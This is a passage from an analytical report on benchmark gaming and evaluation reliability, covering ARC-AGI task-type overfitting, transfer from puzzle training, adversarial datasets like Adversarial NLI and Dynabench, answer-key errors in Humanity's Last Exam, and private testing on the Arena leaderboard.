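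ARC-AGI shows how developers can prepare for private questions. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, such as by filling every enclosed shape with a colour. The test-taker gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and people wrote all the tasks by hand. Official scores come from tasks that developers have not seen.

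A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and the original became known as ARC-AGI-1. At least two people from the general public solved each of the new version's tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which testers send to companies' servers when testing commercial models, and 120 fully private ones for the final scoring of an annual competition.

These precautions target memorisation, and Chollet and his fellow organisers believe that developers have now got around them, perhaps without meaning to. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models can handle tasks somewhat different from those they trained on. So if the public and private tasks are very similar, a model trained on enough public material can do well on the private ones without having seen them.

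Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC tasks are stored as grids of numbers from 0 to 9, and the software that displays them assigns each number a colour. The testers sent only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. It had evidently learned enough about ARC data to recognise the format from the numbers alone.

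But this doesn't show how much the knowledge helped. The organisers publish the training tasks for developers to use, and a model could also pick up the colours from public code or web pages about ARC. A model that knows 3 means green still has to work out the rule of an unseen task. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was intentional, and cannot measure its size.

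*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on the test's interactive successor, describes how a developer could deliberately train a model on this kind of task. The developer asks the model to invent and solve tasks in the ARC style, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The improved model then repeats the process. After millions of tasks, the practice material covers the range of possible tasks so densely that a private task is likely to resemble one the model has already worked through. The Foundation believes something like this has happened, but the colour evidence is the only evidence it offers. Competitors openly use part of the method. The winners of the 2025 competition relied heavily on generated tasks and scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set.

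*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the best private score was 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several of its agents write and test programs for each rule, and another agent revises their answers. One of the selected submissions also used a model trained by reinforcement learning on records of such work. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices. The private scores don't show whether the rise from 24% to 91% came from better general reasoning, practice on grid puzzles, or both.

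Researchers often check for overfitting by comparing public and private scores, which can expose a system that fits the public tasks too closely but not one that fits the whole format. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a solver tuned on the public evaluation tasks scored 76.11% on them and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks. The paper takes this small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 tasks in each set, the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points, so the true difference could be much larger or zero. The larger problem is that practice on grid puzzles would raise both scores, so the gap wouldn't reveal it.

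Small specialised models are better evidence that narrow preparation can raise ARC scores. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. Both models were built for grid puzzles and have nothing like the general abilities of a leading language model. They did work out rules they had not seen, which is a real skill, but a language model with the same score could be far more capable outside the test, and the score would not show the difference.

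### What practice on generated puzzles transfers

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show more directly what a model gains from practice. Researchers train the model on computer-generated puzzles, rewarding correct answers, and then test it on something else.

*PuzzleCraft* (2025), which used three kinds of visual puzzle, provides the clearest case of task-type overfitting. Training a model on one kind reliably improved its results on that kind, but its results on the other two did not improve and sometimes got worse. Training on all three improved results on all three, but this is not evidence of transfer, since the model had practised each kind.

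Training on a wider range of tasks has had better results. *RLVE* (2025) trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 400 puzzle environments that became harder as the model improved. Its average score on six separate reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training added only 0.49 points with more than three times as much computing power. Adding environments consistently improved results on reasoning tasks outside the training set, so the benefit seems to come more from variety than from the amount of practice.

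Mathematics benefits most often. In tests by the Reasoning Gym team, training on algorithmic puzzles substantially improved a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters practised only logic puzzles after its general training. The share of very hard olympiad problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. But a model can improve on this measure by trying more varied approaches, without a matching gain in how reliably it answers a user who asks only once. The model had probably also seen plenty of mathematics in its general training, so the puzzles may have taught it to make better use of what it already knew.

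*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on puzzles often improved mathematics but had inconsistent effects on code. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that puzzles require answers in a fixed format that doesn't suit programming. If so, the model learned ways of formatting answers as well as ways of reasoning, and only some of what it learned was useful on other tasks.

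In *GlyphBench* (2026), researchers used the same procedure in three separate training runs, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. Training on games transferred best to 31 kinds of reasoning problem that none of the runs had used. The comparison favours games, though, because each game task can generate new episodes, while a mathematics problem stays the same every time. Games may have worked better because they offered more varied practice, which would agree with the RLVE result.

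*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) argues that puzzle training improves reasoning itself instead of teaching tricks for particular puzzles. Its evidence from the models' written reasoning includes the length of solutions and how often models correct themselves. This evidence is weak because a model can learn to write longer answers and announce more corrections without reasoning any better. Scores on problems unlike the training puzzles are more convincing.

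Nobody can yet predict reliably which practice will transfer, as PuzzleCraft states. Results from models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters may not hold for leading models, which have already trained on far more varied material and may have less to gain from another set of puzzles. If a test is built on a generator, a higher score after practice could therefore reflect anything from a narrow trick to a broad improvement.

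### When does preparation become skill?

Some people would say that task-type overfitting is just learning, and that there is nothing wrong with it. On this view, if training covers a type of task so thoroughly that a model can do any new example, then the model can do that type of task. Similarly, a student who works through thousands of varied algebra problems and then passes an algebra exam has learned algebra, and nobody accuses the student of gaming the exam.

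This is right when the test covers work people want done. A company that needs Python code repaired should be glad if a model has practised repairing Python code, provided the practice carries over to the company's own projects. The apple puzzles are different because people don't need a model to calculate A − B + C × D. Their scores matter only as evidence of mathematical reasoning, and practising the template weakens that evidence even though the model has learned the template.

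The objection to practice is even stronger for ARC-AGI, because Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills from little experience. A model that has trained on millions of similar puzzles may have real skill at grid puzzles, but its score no longer shows how quickly it learns an unfamiliar one. The same training can therefore be legitimate when the score is used to support one claim and benchmark gaming when it is used to support another. The benchmark's makers have to say which other work the score is supposed to predict before anyone can settle a dispute about such training.

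They can then run a transfer test on that other work. A developer could take two copies of the same model and train the first on look-alikes of the test questions and the second on unrelated material, using the same amount of computing power for each. If the first copy then does better than the second on new test questions but not on the other work, it has overfitted to the task type.

Most results will fall somewhere in between, so evaluators need a baseline for comparison. Suppose past general improvements in models raised scores by 20 points on the test and 15 points on a set of related tasks. A developer then trains a model on tasks that resemble the test, and it gains 20 points on the test but only 3 on the related tasks. At the same ratio, a general improvement that added 3 points on the related tasks would add about 4 on the test, so the other 16 points probably come from training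 on the test's format. This calculation assumes that the two scores rise in proportion, which fails if either score is near the maximum.

Outsiders can't train copies of a commercial model, but they can test finished models on the same knowledge in a different form. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) did this with the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, it asked five models to use the hidden rule in five new ways: write a program for it, judge whether examples follow it, create a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks in the usual way but succeeded at all five new uses on only 21% to 58% of them, a drop of 25 to 52 points depending on the model.

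Much of this drop may come from the scoring. A model that succeeds at each use 90% of the time, independently, will succeed at all five only 59% of the time. To measure how much the variety of uses adds, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed all five. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials that tried each use once, and in 20.2% of trials that tried a single use five times. Most of the failures therefore look like general unreliability, which repeating the same kind of question would also have revealed. When the researchers left out one of the five uses, the difference nearly vanished (15.0% against 14.4%).

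The changes in ranking are harder to explain by the scoring rule, which was the same for all the models. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the usual ARC task, 72.9% to 63.4%, but Kimi succeeded at all five new uses nearly twice as often, 38.6% to 20.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar scores on the usual task, yet Gemini was 20.6 points ahead on the new uses. An ordinary ARC score is evidently a poor guide to how flexibly a model can use the rules it finds. Practice on the usual format could be one reason, since some of these models had probably trained on the public tasks, but the experiment does not separate the effect of practice from other differences between the models.

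Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks, on which the models succeeded at all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time. They estimate that these tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1, so the low scores don't measure how much earlier exposure had helped. They did not test people on the five uses. If people who solve the grids also fail to repair or reverse them, the drop is weaker evidence of what the models lack.

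A better transfer test would match the difficulty of the old and new tasks, include human results, and compare models with known differences in how they practiced that kind of task. Hardt's proposal to give every model the same practice before a test would help with that comparison, but equal practice alone can't show whether the resulting skill is useful for anything else.

The ARC Prize Foundation has drawn the related lesson that its private tasks have to differ in kind from the public examples, not just in their details. A developer who knows only the public examples then can't generate practice tasks that resemble the private ones. But once developers learn what the private tasks are like, they can practise for those too. The makers of a transfer test therefore have to change the types of task from one edition to the next, which takes much more work than putting new numbers into an old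 template.

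## Writing new questions to defeat current models

If developers can prepare models for any kind of task they have seen, test makers can keep looking for kinds that models have not mastered. In adversarial data collection, people write questions, see immediately how a current model answers, and keep trying until it gets one wrong. Other people then check the answer key. Developers train a new model on the collected questions, and the writers repeat the process against the new model. A simpler method is to have a program run a model on existing questions and discard those it answers correctly.

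### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of this loop on natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies a statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, based on a passage. The researchers gave each writer a passage and one of these labels, and the writer had to produce a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The writer's statement, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, is definitely correct given the passage, but the model answered "neither".

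When the model was wrong, two other workers checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the training sets also include statements the model classified correctly.

| Round | Model to fool | Statements that were confirmed errors | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
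| 2 | RoBERTa (several copies) | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa (several copies) | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

The third round added news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the source for the earlier rounds, the error rate fell to 6.92%. The models were becoming harder to fool, although some of the drop after round 1 must come from the switch from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger model. Nie and colleagues argued that continuing the loop would produce a "moving post" instead of a test that eventually saturates.

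In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a web platform for running such rounds. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argued that how easily people fool a model is a better sign of its quality than a score on a fixed test. Eight months later, Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) promised "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate".

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reported confirmed error rates of 33% for natural language inference, 34% for question answering, 35% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 44% for detecting hate speech. The 33% figure is hard to reconcile with the table above. Nearly all of the 170,294 natural language inference examples seem to be the 169,265 in Adversarial NLI, where the overall rate was 9.52%. Even if every later example had fooled the model, the combined rate would be about 10%, so the 33%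 was probably calculated differently.

The hate speech project has better evidence of progress. After four rounds, the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. But the method is expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models improved, and hoped the tests would last long enough to justify it.

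Adversarial NLI has since become a fixed test. Its makers started a fourth round on Dynabench, but Epoch AI's *Adversarial NLI* page still describes a dataset whose results researchers report separately for each round. Facebook handed Dynabench to MLCommons, a consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. MLCommons widened the platform's purpose to include comparing datasets and methods for improving them, so fooling the latest model is no longer its main aim.

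### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether the loop would keep producing better models if it ran for longer. Their mathematical model makes generous assumptions. A perfect solution exists, and in each round developers build a model whose error rate on the current mix of questions is at most ε. Writers then find every question in the whole domain that this model gets wrong. The next mix gives equal weight to the starting questions and to the errors of each earlier model:

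next mix = average of (starting questions, errors of model 1, …, errors of the latest model).

The final answer to each question is the majority vote of all the models. If the starting questions represent the whole domain, the error rate of this vote is at most 11ε² after three rounds, or 0.11% when ε is 1%. But Shirali and colleagues also prove that in some cases the error rate never drops below ε²/8, however many rounds follow.

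For example, suppose there are 10,000 questions and ε is 5%. Model 1 gets 500 questions wrong, and the writers find them all. Half the weight in the next mix goes to these 500. Model 2 gets 25 of them wrong, along with 475 others. Its 500 errors are 5% of the original questions, and the 25 are 5% of model 1's errors, so model 2 meets its target. Model 3 misses the same 25 questions and another 475 that neither earlier model got wrong. When the three models vote, they get only the 25 shared questions wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.25%.

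Models 4 and 5 can then each miss the same 25 questions and 475 new ones. The writers find those 25 every time, but they make up only 5% of each model's errors. A model can therefore get all 25 wrong and still meet its target, and the vote's error rate stays at 0.25%.

This is a worst case, so the researchers also ran simulations, 100 on small images and 50 on natural language inference. They kept only examples that a model of the same design had answered correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error rate still levelled off above zero, and runs that were going badly tended to stay bad. These models had at most 120,000 parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

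Wrong answer keys make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions have random answers in the key. A good model will disagree with the key on about 500 of these, and might get 100 of the sound questions wrong. The questions with random answers then account for 83% of its apparent errors and, after mixing, 47% of the next round's questions. As the model improves on sound questions, bad questions make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this when the share of random answers is larger than ε.

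They also propose a hierarchical design, which runs the three-round process three times. Each later run starts from a mix that includes the errors of the previous runs' combined models, and the three combined models then vote. This reduces the error rate to the order of ε³ instead of ε². If ε is 5%, the error rate would be roughly 0.01% instead of 0.25%, ignoring constant factors. The design requires nine rounds of question writing, one after another, because writers working in parallel might find the same weaknesses. Another layer would take 27 rounds, and the researchers knew of no real study with more than 20.

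The theorem assumes that ε is fixed. In practice, developers also lower ε through better designs and more general training, so models can keep improving even when the loop contributes nothing. The theorem is also about how good the models become, and it does not rule out a stalled loop still producing questions that rank models correctly.

### Twenty rounds in practice

The longest experiment, reported in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), is more encouraging. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten passages for 20 rounds. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. The researchers trained models on each group's statements and tested them on nearly 1,000 statements that specialists had written without trying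 to fool any model.

For the first four rounds, ordinary statements, written without a model, were the best training material. By round 20, the retrained-model group's statements were better. The model trained on them scored 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value because a model needs fewer of them. ALBERT, a different model that nobody had been trying to fool, scored 85.8% after training on the adversarial statements and 83.1% after training on the ordinary ones.

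The experiment doesn't refute the theorem. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy was levelling off, and they used only ten passages so that models would improve quickly. The adversarial training brought no gain on two tests with other passages. That looks like the narrow benefit of task-type overfitting, although here it is the passages that stayed the same. Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier study of question answering by Kaushik and colleagues, which found that one round of adversarial data improved models only on other adversarial questions.

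### Does a test aimed at one model treat others fairly?

Questions that are useful for training can still make a bad test. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose model A gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and model B gets 15 wrong, with only three errors in common. On a test built from A's ten errors, A would score 0% and B would score 70%, although A is the better model.

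Choosing questions that a target model gets wrong creates a new way to game the test. A developer can climb the leaderboard with a model that errs on different questions from the target model, even if it errs just as often. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could do this by avoiding the data that the target model was trained on. They also point out that the test drops questions on any skill the target has already mastered, so a later model could lose that skill without losing points.

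Adversarial NLI reports that a RoBERTa model scored 90.9% on MNLI, an ordinary test of the same task, and a BERT model scored 86.3%. On the round 2 questions, which people had written to defeat RoBERTa, BERT scored 32.6% and RoBERTa 19.3%. Guessing gives 33%, so BERT's lead doesn't show any skill on these questions. After training on round 2 material, RoBERTa scored 44.3% on that round's test, while its MNLI score stayed at about 91%.

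Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection more widely, using a program to filter four existing datasets against each of 18 models. The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none got above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. But the ranking depended heavily on which model they filtered against. All but the weakest models fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model as they did, and none rose. Some of this instability is unsurprising, because small differences decide the order when every model scores near chance. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison relied more on disputed labels.

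Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They recommended writing questions to defeat several models with different designs, and testing on all earlier rounds and good fixed tests as well as the newest round. Keeping the old questions deals with the lost skills. Using several target models reduces the bias against any one of them, but Kiela and colleagues accept that it can't guarantee fairness to future models.

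Bowman and Dahl prefer competitions in which writers try to write questions that fool each system separately, and the organisers compare how hard each one was to fool. That way, no model has to answer questions chosen because another model got them wrong. But the organisers would need equally skilled writers for each system and a new round of question-writing for every new model.

### Humanity's Last Exam

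Recent test makers have mostly kept the filter and dropped the repeated training. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) intended *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, to be the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, a question with an exact answer went to human reviewers only if several leading models had all got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter, and the final public test has 2,500 questions.

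Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly at launch in January 2025. The filter had ensured that scores started low, but they later rose because models improved. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 46.44%, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article, and the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is now 54.8%. The official leaderboard excludes tools, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, so scores achieved with tools are not directly comparable.

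Some of the rise could come from contamination, because the questions and answers are public. The organisers kept a private set of similar questions to check for this, but Scale Labs publishes no scores on it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to unseen questions.

The filter also let through many wrong answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The organisers later checked a health-focused subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% using a counting method closer to FutureHouse's.

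Filtering makes such errors far more common among the remaining questions than among the submissions. Suppose only 5% of the 70,000 submitted questions had wrong answers in the key. Models would almost never give the same wrong answers, so nearly all of these 3,500 questions would pass the filter. They would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that reached human review. The reviewers had little chance of catching them all because, as The Decoder reports, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full.

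The prizes may also have encouraged trick questions. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, forum user Metacelsus cites a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured how these faults affect scores. It confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct, revised others, and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

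Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, which makes the leading models harder to tell apart. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers 50% of the questions correctly will score about 40%, and one that answers 90% correctly will score about 72%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32, and no model can score above 80% without reproducing some of the errors.

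The Center for AI Safety now maintains HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that it corrects with help from outside experts. For the September 2026 edition, it also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Scale Labs presents HLE-Rolling as the version to use once leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. HLE-Rolling fixes known errors, but choosing questions because they are hard for models again favours questions whose official answers are wrong, so the replacements need more careful checking than the easy questions they replaced.

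## How private testing affects public-vote leaderboards

Arena is a website where the public compares AI models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Users write the questions and judge the answers. New questions arrive all day and there is no answer key to memorise, so the site is well protected against the simplest kind of benchmark gaming. But developers can test many private versions of a model there and release the one voters like best. They also receive conversations from the site, which they can use for training.

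### From a prompt to a rating

On Arena, a user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The user picks the better answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after the vote, and votes cast after the names appear don't count. Arena calls each comparison a battle and draws a new pair of models for the next one.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model has a positive strength θ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

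P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then converts them to a scale like the one used in chess:

rating = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ.

A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of its battles, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. The formula does not account for ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both bad" votes.

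Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, B wins 60 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 2.25, which gives ratings of 1000, 1070 and 1141. The model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time.

Such predictions depend on assumptions that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. Sampling has to be unbiased, meaning that a model's recorded votes are typical of how it performs. Strength has to be transitive, so that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A is stronger than C. The comparisons have to be connected, with a chain of battles linking every model to every other. If two groups of models never meet, the votes can't show which group is stronger.

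Arena can correct some kinds of biased sampling. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if one of its maker's models had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings, which it can do because it knows where each answer appeared and which model wrote the earlier replies.

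Even without bias, a rating based on a limited number of votes is uncertain. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

Singh and colleagues used data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The public data leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who made them. They found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

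These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origin. Several systems that belonged to LMArena answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, and the researchers corrected these answers by hand. Another 14 private models remained unidentified. But in its published reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena does not dispute the figure of 27.

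Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one developer tested 27 private versions and then made one model public, which ranked second. The researchers could not see the private versions' scores, so they don't know whether the developer chose the highest-scoring one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that the Llama 4 model that did well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public.

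Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many versions as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it. In that policy, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, did say that it worked with developers to "bring their latest models to community for preview testing". But LMArena's reply also promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had left this unclear, so a small developer could have read it without learning that it was allowed to enter 27 versions.

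LMArena also points out that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it did for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that access was not limited to the largest companies. It is weaker evidence that everyone knew of the option, because Cohere started private testing only for this study, after learning in discussions with LMArena that others were doing it.

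#### A boost of 100 points or 11?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests several versions and publishes the best. With ten versions, the best score was about 100 points above the average. LMArena objects that the researchers drew the scores from a bell curve whose width they chose themselves. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

LMArena is right that the 100-point boost was not measured. The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point boost requires versions of the same model to differ by a standard deviation of about 65 points. The researchers give no evidence for a spread that large. An appendix to the same paper describes the simulated boost as 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation of only about 27 points.

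But the 11-point estimate excludes any gain from picking a version that voters actually prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, reports that LMArena's own experiment used identical submissions, whose scores can differ only by luck in the votes.

The researchers and LMArena nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the researchers calculate a boost of 17.7 points, but their approximation is somewhat too high for 50 versions. The exact figure under their assumptions is about 14, compared with LMArena's 11. The number of votes matters more than this disagreement. At 1,000 votes per version, which is now Arena's minimum, the exact figure rises to about 25 points.

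#### What disappears with fresh votes

In practice a developer's versions differ both in how much voters like them and in luck. Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points. Each version gets about 1,200 votes, so measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of

√(15² + 10²) = 18 points.

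On average, the highest observed rating will be about 28 points (1.54 × 18) above that of the average version. True differences make up 69% of the variance (225/325), so about 19 of the 28 points are real and about 9 are luck. With 27 versions instead of ten, the highest rating would be about 36 points above the average, of which 25 would be real.

The luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to new ones, so a rating that uses only new votes loses the 9 points on average. If Arena pools 1,200 old votes with 1,200 new ones, about 4 points of luck remain. LMArena is therefore right that luck fades as votes accumulate, but it fades more slowly if the old votes still count toward the rating.

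The other 19 points remain no matter how many people vote. In the technical note, LMArena argues that this is not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This defence is reasonable if the leaderboard is only supposed to show which released model Arena's voters prefer, because the chosen version is better by that standard.

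But the 19 points may mislead the many people who read the leaderboard as a ranking of general quality. The chosen version's true rating is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average of the other private versions. If voters' preferences among the versions have a correlation of 0.5 with another quality, such as accuracy in legal work, the chosen version will be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in that quality. If the correlation is zero, it will be no better than a version picked at random. If the correlation is negative, which could happen if voters like confident answers, it will be worse. Nobody has published this correlation for the private versions of a leading model.

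The 19 points can also mislead people who compare developers. If two companies make equally good models, but one tests ten versions and the other submits only one, the first will lead by 19 points on average, once luck no longer affects the scores. A model with that lead wins about 53% of battles. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

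#### The Aya Vision submissions

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the researchers had left out the margins of error. It gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20, so the intervals overlap widely.

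If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, roughly the size of the gap. LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but the researchers' argument relies on that same noise. They knew the copies were identical, and they argue that a developer can publish whichever copy happens to score higher. With two copies and this much noise, choosing the higher score would add about 7 points on average.

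The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If the margins of error were similar to the smaller model's, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. But the researchers describe these scores as the highest and lowest they obtained, so the gap may overstate the typical difference. One pair is also far too small a sample to estimate the spread among 27 versions.

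Banning private versions would not remove all the luck from the top of a leaderboard, because the leader is also the best of many public models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks, not including Arena, by repeatedly drawing random samples of each benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. They estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the excess was 0.9 points, which was larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

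### Who gets the conversations

Private testing also gives developers data. When a model in a battle runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives the user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of battles.

| Group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
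| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. LMArena counts models such as Llama and Gemma as open because anyone can download them, while the researchers group them separately from fully open-source models. The researchers' two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

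The data is still concentrated among a few developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it, 68 times as much as Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI combined. Private versions contribute to this concentration. When Cohere went from one private version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

How often the site shows each model also matters. Singh and colleagues report that on some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of the battles they sampled, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. These figures exaggerate the difference because they are the highest daily rates from samples of 100 to 200 battles. Taking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates the result, as it does for private versions. OpenAI's 34% was 34 of 100 battles on one day, when GPT-4.5 had just come out.

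LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Its May 2025 policy also gave new models five times the normal sampling weight until they had 3,000 votes (LMArena, 2025). Showing a model more often doesn't by itself raise its rating, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the number and strength of opponents. It does make the rating more precise and give the developer more conversations.

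#### Old prompts in a live test

Past Arena conversations help predict what users will ask next, because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models had on Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month would have eliminated 20% of the prompts on average. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again in January word for word, and 9% appeared in the same or very similar words.

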